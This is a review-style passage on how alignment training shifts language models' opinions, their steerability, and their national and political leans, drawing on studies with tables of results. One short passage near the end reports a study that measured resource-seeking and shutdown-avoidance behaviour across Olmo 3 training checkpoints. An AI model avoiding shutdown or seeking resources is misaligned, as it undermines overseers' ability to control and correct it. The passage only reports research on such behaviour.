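The models started out highly steerable. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction, and by the end of SFT the steerability of Llama 3.1 was close to zero. Steerability also fell on topics the training had not covered. The loss was greater when RLHF or DPO used a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. The models remained steerable for longer in free text, and some versions that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it.

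A model might fail in this way because it ignores the instruction or because it can no longer identify which action fits the principle. To find out which, the researchers asked the models which action expressed the principle in the same dilemmas. When steering failed, the models usually answered this question incorrectly too. The researchers then trained the final Llama models on these recognition questions alone. After a small number of updates, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained default. Some of this recovery may be transfer between similar tasks, since the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording. Still, the quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the other view hard to elicit without erasing it.

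Developers train commercial models for many aims at once, and the models Bućan and colleagues tested readily followed opposing personas. Total loss of steerability is therefore a risk of heavy one-sided training, but current assistants show little sign of it.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep one view from taking over by default. A developer sets a target mix of views, and training penalises departures from it. In theory, the share of answers that express a view then becomes

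share ∝ (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. If ordinary RLHF would lead to a 99–1 split and the target is 60–40, an α of 0.5 gives 92–8 and an α of 0.9 gives about 70–30. In a first test on a small Llama model, the method moved the default mix on one value closer to its target while training rewarded one side of another. Whether it also preserves steerability is unknown.

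### Training on survey answers

If alignment training had destroyed a model's information about groups, the model should predict their answers less accurately than its base version even after both are trained on surveys. In an appendix, Suh and colleagues compare the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B before and after training on Pew answers from 22 groups. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the models' predictions and the groups' real answers. The second survey, the General Social Survey, comes from a different organisation and was not used in training.

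| | Pew questions: base | Pew questions: chat | General Social Survey: base | General Social Survey: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before survey training | 0.173 | 0.308 | 0.206 | 0.383 |
| After survey training | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.121 | 0.148 |

Before this training, the chat version did much worse than a uniform guess, which scores 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the other survey. Afterwards, it nearly matched the base version on the Pew questions, and the gap between them on the other survey had shrunk by about 85%. The chat version either had kept most of the useful information or could easily relearn it.

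The base version also needed the training. Among humans, groups disagree more the further apart they are in education. Before this training, the model's answers did not follow that pattern when it answered as people with different levels of education. Afterwards they roughly did, although the training data covered only two of the six levels. This was a small 2023 model, tested with multiple-choice answer letters, and the newer base models did better when they answered in interview form.

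Survey training can also reduce variety. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short portraits of real World Values Survey respondents from twelve countries and compared the spread of the models' answers with that of the respondents' answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had 1.22 times the human spread. The SFT version, Tulu 3, had 0.59 times the human spread and was barely more accurate. Ziaei then trained the DPO version of Tulu 3 further on survey answers. It gave the respondent's actual answer 57.9% of the time, up from 49.7%, but its spread fell from 0.64 to 0.50 of the human level, and to 0.11 for Nigeria. Raising the temperature to 1 barely changed the overall spread.

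The two results are compatible because the training had different goals. When Suh and colleagues trained on only each group's most common answer, instead of its whole distribution, the distance on the Pew questions fell no lower than 0.163. Ziaei used DPO on pairs of answers from individual people, which favours one best guess per person. A short portrait can't determine someone's answer, so even ideal guesses would vary less than people's actual answers. A ratio below 1 is therefore unsurprising for an accurate model, but that doesn't justify the fall after Tulu 3's SFT, which barely improved accuracy.

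### An assistant playing a part, or answers with less spread?

Grief-Albert and colleagues offer two explanations for why alignment makes models worse emulators. The first builds on the Assistant character that Marks and colleagues describe. An aligned model that speaks as a Republican would be an Assistant playing a Republican, and the same character would give every group's answers. This would also explain the good estimates, since a helpful assistant uses what it knows to answer a factual question. The second, simpler explanation is that training has concentrated the model's answers, with no character involved.

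The results of Zhou and colleagues favour the simpler explanation, at least for the models of 7 to 9 billion parameters they tested. They flattened each version's probabilities with a single temperature, chosen to fit human answers. The loss from picking the more responsive version then fell from as much as 1.41 nats to at most 0.005. A temperature can't improve what a model has learned about Republicans' opinions, so excess certainty must have caused most of the loss. The models still got which group supported something more right only 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time. But the base models did about as badly, so this weakness was there before alignment.

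Adjusting the temperature corrects only the totals for each question. It doesn't produce people who differ from one another and hold consistent views, which the simulated publics of Bang and colleagues lacked. The assistant account may explain this better. A base model can write a different Republican each time it continues an interview with one, whereas an Assistant may play the same typical Republican every time. Grief-Albert and colleagues put one survey question in each interview, so their data can't show whether each of the base models' respondents gives consistent answers across questions. Asking several questions in the same interview would test that. They suggest finding the stage of training at which the variety disappears and checking whether different personas rely on shared representations inside the model.

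## Does alignment training pull models toward American and Western publics?

Aligned models tend to answer opinion surveys more like people in the United States and other Western countries than like people elsewhere. Durmus and colleagues reported this in 2023, after putting questions from their new dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, to an aligned model from Anthropic. The model's answers were closest to those of Americans, Canadians, Australians and some European and South American publics. Translating the questions did not change this pattern, and when asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans than like Russians.

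Asking the model how a Russian would answer brought it closer to Russian opinion overall, but it could overshoot. About 31% of Russians and a similar share of Americans told pollsters that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would answer.

Testing a single aligned model can't show where its Western lean came from. Anthropic pretrained this one mostly on English text, and North Americans supplied most of the human feedback, so either could be responsible. Anthropic also trained it on written principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the US. Without the base model's answers, nobody could tell whether alignment training created the lean, strengthened it or weakened it. The study's only evidence on this is in a footnote, where Durmus and colleagues report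 that they varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This is some evidence against RLHF as the cause, but the study didn't test the other parts of alignment training.

### Closer to the US than to Jordan, China and Nigeria

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models at successive stages of training. They tested nine 7-billion-parameter models, which were the Llama 2 and Mistral base models and seven models that developers had made from them. They chose the country with the most survey data from each of seven world regions and kept the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that all seven publics had answered. They measured how much closer each model was to the US than to each of the other six countries. The table shows this lead for Llama 2 in percentage points of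 similarity, with a negative number where the model was closer to the other country.

| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other aligned models showed similar trends, and Ryan and colleagues put the relative loss of agreement at around 2 to 5%. Every base model was closer to Nigeria than to the US, and this reversed in every aligned model. The US lead over Germany, Brazil and Australia did not change significantly, so the shift favoured a group of countries that includes Brazil rather than the US in particular.

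These figures are also relative. On questions from the same collection, Sorensen and colleagues found that aligned models matched Americans' answers less closely than their base models did. Alignment training may therefore move a model away from every public, but less far from Americans than from Jordanians.

Less varied answers can produce this pattern even if the model's majority answer stays the same. Suppose 70% of Americans and 55% of Jordanians answer yes to a question, and a base model answers yes 60% of the time. The model is 10 points from the Americans and 5 from the Jordanians. If alignment training raises its share of yes answers to 99%, it is 29 points from the Americans and 44 from the Jordanians. Its majority answer is still yes, but it is now closer to the Americans than to the Jordanians. Some of the measured shift could come from this effect, but the similarity scores can't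 show how much.

Ryan and colleagues also found an American advantage in a task that doesn't involve opinions. Models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives the other hints. Before alignment training, the models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. One SFT version of Mistral improved by 29 points on the American transcripts, 20 on the Nigerian ones and 15 on the Indian ones.

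### A reward model's ranking of countries

One of the nine models, Starling, came with a public reward model, so Ryan and colleagues could check whether the training signal favoured certain countries. They collected 554 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in each of 181 countries as the answer. They then ranked the countries by the reward model's scores, reversing the order for unflattering questions. On average, the US ranked above 99.4% of the other countries, with only Morocco ahead of it. For the roughly twenty countries that the pollster Gallup had asked Americans about, the ranking's correlation with Americans' ratings was 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023. But the comparisons used to train Starling came from GPT-4, so a reward model can match American opinion without American raters.

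Starling, the language model trained with these rewards, did not adopt the ranking. When Ryan and colleagues ranked countries by the probability Starling assigned to the same sentences, the order stayed close to that of the Mistral base model and correlated poorly with the reward model's. They suggest that a reward model can change only the kinds of answer that come up during training, and that questions about rating countries rarely came up. The probability of a sentence also depends on how common the country's name is, which may explain some of the mismatch with the reward scores. Still, the closeness to the base model suggests that training barely changed these preferences. A slanted reward model is therefore not enough to show that the finished model has the same slant.

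### Taking sides between countries

If alignment training passes on the outlook of the people who carry it out, it should move Chinese companies' models in a different direction from American companies' models. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested this with the base and aligned versions of seven models: Qwen, Baichuan, Yi and GLM from China, Llama and Gemma from the US, and Mistral from France. The models had to choose which of two countries in a conflict had acted more justifiably. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate.

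The researchers put eight countries into the two roles, in every pairing and in both orders. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model biased towards China should name the other country here, but a model biased towards a letter or the first country mentioned may not. The main results use only the 31 of 79 scenarios that passed this test consistently.

Bladon and Bent report the preference for China in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing it, where zero is neutral. The Qwen 2.5 base model scored −0.15, equivalent to choosing China 46% of the time, and the aligned version scored +2.91, equivalent to 95%.

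| Chinese model | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved toward China, and all three Western models moved away from it, by 0.72 to 2.04. So six of the seven moved in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's country.

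The result for Qwen held up in several checks. Its preference persisted across three rewordings of the question, and an instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced it by about half. When the researchers replaced real countries with invented ones, Qwen favoured Zhaodong most and Bretherland least, while Mistral had the opposite preference. Among real countries, the size of Qwen's preference was over +4 against Japan and the US but only +0.78 against Indonesia.

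The evidence for the general claim about developers is much weaker. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A t-test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but with only seven models, that result depends heavily on a few large shifts.

Two of the seven comparisons are also doubtful. The GLM base model behaved unlike the other six, and its developers may already have trained it on instructions. The Mistral base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the two answer letters, and the aligned version put 9% on them in English, so the score ignores nearly all of the probability in both models. Without GLM and Mistral, four of five models moved in the expected direction. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. Yi's status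 as the exception also depends on the scoring method. The model put about 40% of its probability on opening its answer with a bracket and most of the rest on introductory words. It seemed to move toward China when the researchers scored the first thing it wrote, but not when they supplied the bracket and scored the letter after it.

A model that moves away from China does not necessarily favour its own country, either. The aligned Mistral model scored −1.46 for France when asked in English and favoured France only when asked in French (+0.45). The Western models' lean against China was weakest when the opponent was the US.

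Qwen's strong preference for China in its letter probabilities largely disappeared when the researchers asked each aligned model to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Qwen then chose China about as often as the opposing country, because it tended to pick whichever country was option B and argue for that one. Its average preference for China when it chose a letter fell from +2.91 to +0.84, while GLM's went from nearly neutral to −2.47. All these models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

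The study's title is also stronger than its evidence supports. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell which part of post-training matters or whether any developer intended the effect. They also can't rule out that base models have preferences that a forced choice doesn't reveal. Other researchers have traced political leanings to the pretraining text.

A larger study of aligned models found no sign that national bias follows the developer. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the person affected. Models from both countries were slightly more willing to help weaken someone on the American side than someone on the Chinese side, although the researchers had expected models to side with their developer's country. Refusal rates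 differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. The study included no base models, so it can't show what alignment training contributed.

### Chinese models with American answers

Chinese models resemble Americans in their answers to questions about personal morality. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of people in both countries. One questionnaire consisted of 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. The researchers measured how closely a model and a person agreed on which actions were more or less acceptable, on a scale where 1 is an identical pattern and 0 is no relation.

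The models were 0.30 more similar to American respondents than to Chinese ones. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American models. On the second questionnaire, about moral principles such as care and loyalty, the developer's country made no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese reduced the gap only slightly.

The result depends on a few subjects. The models and the American respondents were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming benefits one isn't entitled to. Five models are missing from the main World Values Survey comparison because they refused some questions every time. The second questionnaire is weaker evidence because the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese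 people's ratings.

Other studies also place aligned models close to the US. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) used a 24-question survey of cultural values and found that the US was the closest country for all models by a wide margin. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight models with 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was closest to the US (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and scored only 0.817 for China. Asking in Chinese raised its score for China to 0.850. However, these scores come from the models' percentage estimates, not their direct answers.

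Haslett and colleagues could only speculate about why Chinese models answer like Americans. Chinese developers may have used the output of American models in pretraining or alignment training. Pretraining data could also favour the American answers, since about half of the text on the web is in English. So could alignment training that teaches models to be harmless, since the Americans rated avoiding harm to others as more important than the Chinese respondents did. Haslett and colleagues tested no base models, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

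These results are compatible with Qwen's preference for China in international conflicts, because a model can answer questions about divorce as Americans do and still favour China in a dispute over airspace. A 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was among the models that answered more like Americans, and a smaller model from the same family favoured China in the conflict scenarios.

### Models that move in different directions

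If alignment training generally made models more Western, it might also make them more individualistic. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested something close to this in *Whose Norms?*, using scenarios in which a personal preference conflicts with a local custom. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest may wait for the host or start while the food is hot. Compared with their base versions, the aligned Llama model sided with personal preferences much more often and Qwen slightly more often, while DeepSeek and Mistral followed custom more.

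This pattern doesn't follow the developer's country, since each direction includes one Chinese and one Western model. It is only indirect evidence about Western opinion, because some of the customs are Western, such as tipping in American restaurants, and a person of any nationality might advise a guest to respect the host's customs.

### How much depends on the questionnaire

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, argue that the Western result comes partly from how researchers measure it. They put 12 aligned models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses ten survey questions to place countries on two scales, one from concern with survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed, and all ten, including the Chinese ones, landed in the self-expression half.

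The models' exact positions were unreliable. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from one another. For 42% of model-question pairs, rewording the prompt and repeating the question produced more variation than the typical difference between models.

This is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is closer to a particular country than another, but a weaker objection to the finding that models are Western as a group. The noise measure compares variation within a model with differences between models, so it will also be high when all the models' positions are similar. The shared position was much more stable across changes in wording than the differences between models were.

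The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Both this map and the survey used by Haslett and colleagues include homosexuality and abortion, on which Western publics are comparatively liberal, so a model with liberal views on sexual morality will look Western even if it shares few other Western opinions. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English. Models that refuse questions drop out of the comparison. AceGPT, which was built for Arabic speakers, has no position on the map because it would not answer the question about national pride.

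### Toward the US, toward the developer's country, or neither?

Aligned models, whoever built them, resemble Americans and other Western publics more than most other publics on surveys of social and moral values. This is the best-supported claim, and it is less certain that alignment training caused the resemblance. The direct evidence comes mainly from nine small models released in 2023. It shows alignment training moving models toward the US relative to Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to Germany, Brazil or Australia. Part of that shift may only reflect less variety in the models' answers.

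The evidence does not support a general rule that models move toward their developer's country. Alignment training gave Qwen 2.5 a strong national preference in forced choices, but the other Chinese models ended near neutral or leaning against China. The direction probably depends on the developer's data and goals, which most of the companies have not published in enough detail to check.

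## Does a model's political lean come from pretraining or from alignment training?

When aligned models have to pick a side on American political questions, they mostly pick the left-leaning one, whichever company built them. This lean could come from pretraining, if the web pages and books used for it contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text. It could also come from alignment training, if the example answers and preference judgments favour left-leaning replies.

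If a model's left lean comes from pretraining, the base model should already lean left on the same issues as its corpus, and alignment training should change little. If the lean comes from alignment training, base models should show no consistent lean, and models aligned with different data should lean differently. Both could also contribute, with pretraining giving the model a slight lean that alignment training brings out. Base models would then look neutral on a questionnaire, because their erratic answers would mostly hide the lean, but a more suitable measure would show that they lean left.

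### Further training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, separately on each of six collections of text. Three came from news sites and three from Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each source. The researchers then gave every version the Political Compass Test, whose economic and social scores run from −10 (left-wing or liberal) to 10 (right-wing or conservative). RoBERTa fills in blanks, so they compared the probabilities it gave to words like "agree" and "disagree" in the sentence "I ___ with this statement". GPT-2 wrote a response, and another model classified the response's stance.

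Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news text changed it by 0.64. Training on more partisan text, or for longer, did not push the model to the ends of the scale.

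Only the training text differed between versions, so this is good evidence that partisan text can cause a lean. It is weaker evidence about where the lean of today's assistants comes from. These models finished their training on text from one side only, whereas an ordinary corpus mixes text from all sides. Both models are also tiny by current standards. And continued pretraining on a small, selected set of texts works much like supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show which stage of ordinary training matters more.

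### How much of the training data leans left?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open models with separate corpora (Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). Two language models together labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most of the neutral documents had nothing to do with politics.

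| Data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT examples | Olmo 3 SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
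| DPO examples | Olmo 3 DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The alignment data contain less political content than the pretraining data, but that content is more one-sided. The count of left-leaning DPO examples doesn't show which way DPO training shifts the model, because each example includes a rejected answer as well as a preferred one.

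The labelling is imperfect. On news articles that people had rated, the two models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. They also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as partisan. About 95% of the documents in the pretraining corpora are neutral, so even a much lower error rate could distort the counts.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the partisan documents came from. In the three corpora that record web addresses, 80% to 86% of the documents from rated outlets came from left-leaning ones. But the researchers classified 74 of the 94 rated outlets (79%) as left-leaning, so the result depends heavily on that classification.

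### Do models repeat the stances in their data?

Ceron and colleagues then compared the models with their data on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. If 80 documents support a policy and 20 oppose it, the data's stance is (80 − 20) / (80 + 20) = 0.6. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters compare parties, such as a proposal for free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. They presented each statement in 72 ways, 30 times each, and averaged the 2,160 answers.

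Across the eight issues, the Olmo 3 base model's stances correlated with those in Dolma 3 at 0.92 and with those in Dolmino 3 at 0.91. The correlation was 0.96 between the SFT model and the SFT data, and 0.93 between the DPO model and the DPO data. Falcon 2's stances correlated with those in its corpus at 0.88. Pythia's correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. Ceron and colleagues conclude that a model's stances already match its data after pretraining.

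These correlations are less informative than their size suggests. Each is based on only eight policies, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.91 runs from 0.59 to 0.98, so the rise to 0.96 after SFT may be chance. The choice of policies also helps produce high values, because supporting four of them counts as left-leaning and supporting the other four counts as right-leaning. If a corpus and a model both lean left, both will tend to have positive stances on the first four and negative stances on the rest, which is enough for a strong correlation. Much of the result may therefore reflect only a shared overall lean. However, most of the datasets and most of the models also had a weak stance on law and order, which is some evidence of a more specific match.

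The correlations cannot show which data shaped a model, because all six datasets lean the same way on every issue and the pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. The SFT model would probably match Dolma 3 closely too. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causes, and they could follow only Olmo 3 through every stage of training.

A correlation also ignores how strong the stances are. A base model whose stances are a tenth as strong as those of its corpus can still have a correlation of 1 with it. The base models' stances were weak. Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four. Still, the Olmo 3 base model leaned in the same direction as its aligned versions, which is evidence that alignment training doesn't create the whole lean. The assistant-style text in the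 model's midtraining data weakens this evidence, though.

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier OLMo model's views on 32 US Supreme Court cases. According to Ceron and colleagues, the views correlated strongly with the training data but not significantly with the instruction or preference data used for alignment. However, the instruction data had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the preference data for only 10, so the study could easily have missed a real link.

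### Why a base model can score near zero

The argument that political lean comes from alignment training began with base models that seemed to have no lean. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 aligned models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most tests placed the aligned models left of centre. The base models scored close to the centre, and their scores were mostly no different from those produced by choosing answers at random.

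About 42% of the base models' replies contained no valid answer, compared with 11% for the aligned models. Rozado's manual labels matched the automatic ones on 93% of the sampled replies from aligned models but only 56% of those from base models. Rozado therefore treats the base-model results as inconclusive. Rozado writes that the lean could have been in the pretraining text all along and have emerged only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning was politically neutral.

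A model can score near zero in several ways. On a hypothetical questionnaire with ten left-wing and ten right-wing statements, the score is the number of left-wing statements a model agrees with minus the number of right-wing ones. A model that agrees with every left-wing statement and no right-wing ones scores 10. The table shows average results for four models.

| How the model answers | Left-wing statements accepted | Right-wing statements accepted | Score |
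|---|---|---|---|
| Holds firm views, half from each side | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Answers at random | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Is fully left-wing but answers at random 80% of the time | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Only the model with firm views is politically balanced. The model in the last row has a strong lean of 10, but noise in its answers reduces its score to 2. Repeating the test, as Rozado did ten times, makes that score more precise but no closer to 10. Repetition can still distinguish firm views from random answers, because only firm views stay the same each time. Reversing the wording of each statement identifies a model that agrees with everything.

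Base models can favour "yes" or "no" regardless of what a question asks. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the Llama and OLMo base models gave no usable yes-or-no answers until the prompt included worked examples. With examples, the Llama 3.1 8B base model leaned towards "yes" on all but one of the questions, and the OLMo base model said "no" disproportionately often. Either habit can make a model look neutral on a balanced questionnaire but seem to hold a political position on an unbalanced one.

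### Other measures find a mild lean in base models

A political lean that questionnaires miss may still appear in what base models write. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, had base and aligned models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures. The base models again scored near the centre on orientation tests, but they leaned mildly left on three other measures. They used more of the phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, their recommendations were mostly left-leaning, and they wrote more warmly about left-of-centre figures. The aligned models also leaned left, generally further than the base models.

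The phrase count is the weakest of these measures. Rozado acknowledges that Democratic phrases such as "gun violence" and "affordable care" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". A model that Rozado trained to be right-wing used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones, which suggests the measure itself tilts left. The other two measures don't have this problem, although both depend on the judgment of GPT-4o mini, an aligned model.

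In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern for candidates. They asked the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen 1.5 72B about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and scored how positive the replies were. The table shows how much more positive the replies were about Biden than about Trump.

| Subject of the questions | Base | Aligned | Base as a share of aligned |
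|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | 0.127 | 0.184 | 69% |
| Positive aspects of their policies | 0.070 | 0.159 | 44% |
| Negative aspects of their policies | 0.012 | 0.117 | 10% |

The base models already favoured Biden on neutral questions, and alignment training moved them towards him on every type of question. Pretraining appears to account for most of the preference on neutral questions, but alignment training appears to account for nearly all of it on questions about the policies' drawbacks.

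### Matched pairs on an election survey

The strongest recent evidence that a model's political lean comes from alignment training is in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* by Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). They put policy questions from two waves of the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, to the base and aligned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each version answered every question ten times, with the order of the two options reversed in half of the runs. They then used its most common answer to each question to place it on the same scale as the survey's respondents.

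On the 2022 questions, the aligned models all scored around −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat (−3.06). Alignment training moved Falcon 2.9 points to the left and Qwen 3.4 points. The base versions of both had scored near people who identify with neither party. Llama moved only 1.0 point, because its base version already scored −1.73, between the average weak and strong Democrat. But Llama's apparent starting point depends on the questions. On the 2024 questions, its base version was also near the centre, and alignment training moved it by 1.6 points.

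Noise is a less plausible explanation for these near-centre scores than for Rozado's. Taking the most common of ten answers removes much of the randomness, and the base models' preferred answers stayed the same more than 85% of the time when the options were swapped. The researchers dropped a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base model always chose the first option. But a model that answered "Support" to everything would pass the swap test and end up with a mixture of liberal and conservative positions.

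Aldahoul and colleagues also report that alignment training makes a model's positions more coherent. They count each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and treat lower variance as greater coherence. With only two possible values, the variance is always 1 minus the square of the average, so the gain in coherence is the same leftward shift measured again. For example, an even mixture of answers gives a variance of 1, and 80% liberal answers give 0.64, about the level of a strong partisan.

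A better test of consistency is whether a model takes the same stance when the wording changes. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) showed posts by politicians to three models, each before and after alignment training, and asked for the models' stances in five ways. Alignment training made the stances slightly more stable at most. With neutral and unsure answers excluded, agreement across the five ways of asking rose from 63.0% to 70.3% for Qwen 2.5 14B and from 70.1% to 73.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but barely changed for Gemma 3 12B (67.8% to 68.2%).

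Alignment training had a clearer effect on how often the models took no side. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Alignment training can therefore make a model more neutral when neutral answers are allowed, but more left-leaning when it has to pick a side.

### Can a slight lean in the corpus explain a strong one in the assistant?

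Alignment training can strengthen a lean without adding any political content, because raters prefer familiar text and training on their ratings makes common answers more common. In Dolma 3, 64% of partisan documents lean left. If a base model gave left-leaning answers at the same rate, and alignment training cubed the odds of such answers, the rate would rise to 85%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the share of documents in a corpus isn't the same as the probability of an answer.

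However, this mechanism can't change which answer is more common. The Falcon and Qwen base models preferred liberal and conservative answers about equally often, while about 80% of the aligned versions' answers were liberal, so at least three in ten answers must have changed from conservative to liberal. Unless the base models' answers reflected a bias towards a particular response option, such as "Support", something in alignment training must have favoured the liberal answers. One-sided SFT examples like those Ceron and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data are a plausible cause, but nobody has counted such examples in the data for Falcon 3 or Qwen.

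The evidence suggests that both stages contribute, in proportions that vary between models and topics. The pretraining corpora lean left, and several base models lean mildly left when researchers use methods other than questionnaires. Alignment training then usually moves models further left on forced-choice questions. The base models with the clearest leans were mostly large ones, such as Llama 3.1 70B and those in the Biden–Trump comparison. Larger base models may answer more coherently, which would make their lean easier to detect, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

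Some preferences may come much more from alignment training. In the conflict scenarios of Bladon and Bent, Qwen's preference for China appeared only after alignment training, even though the base model had learned mainly from Chinese-language text. Web text often discusses welfare and the environment, usually with a recognisable majority view, but it contains no answer for a model to copy about an invented airspace incident. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) describes a similar division in the Olmo 3 models, though this is only an analogy for political opinions. One kind of bias was mostly set during pretraining, and another grew at every later stage.

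### An experiment that could separate the stages

Researchers could test the role of alignment data by changing its political content and nothing else. Olmo 3 suits this test because its base model and alignment data are public. Only about 2.6% of the sampled SFT documents and 2.3% of the DPO documents were partisan, so researchers could remove them, repeat the alignment training from the same base model, and compare the result with the original. If the lean disappeared, the partisan documents were responsible. If it remained, it came from pretraining or from the remaining alignment documents.

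The researchers would need to vary the pretraining text as well to separate those two possibilities. They could train several small models from scratch on corpora that differ only in their balance of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, then align them all with the same non-political examples. If pretraining sets the direction, the aligned models should lean different ways, even if their base versions all score near zero. If they all lean left, the non-political examples are the likely cause. Rozado suggests that a model might generalise from cultural norms in its examples to political questions the examples don't cover. Repeating the experiment with non-political examples from a different source would test this explanation.

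Researchers would need to give the base and aligned versions of a model the same prompts, with worked examples so that the base version can answer. They would also need to include a reversed version of each statement to detect a tendency to agree with any statement. They should also collect free-text answers and report each issue separately, since a single left–right score could hide a case where pretraining determines a model's views on welfare and alignment training determines its views on migration.

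## Which stage of post-training moves opinions?

Alignment training has several stages. To find out which one changed an answer, researchers save checkpoints during training and ask each one the same questions, since comparing only the base and finished models doesn't show when the change happened. If support for immigration rises between the last checkpoint before supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the first one after it, the change happened during SFT.

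Comparing only the first and last checkpoints of a training stage can hide a temporary rise or fall. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) scored Olmo 3 checkpoints on 76 tasks for behaviour such as seeking resources or avoiding shutdown. The score rose from 25% after SFT to 38% after DPO and 46% partway through reinforcement learning, then fell below its SFT level by the end.

Comparing checkpoints can show at which stage opinions changed, but not why. SFT and preference optimisation use different data as well as different algorithms, and each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. Researchers therefore also start several training runs from the same model and change only the data or only the algorithm.

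### Two sets of example answers

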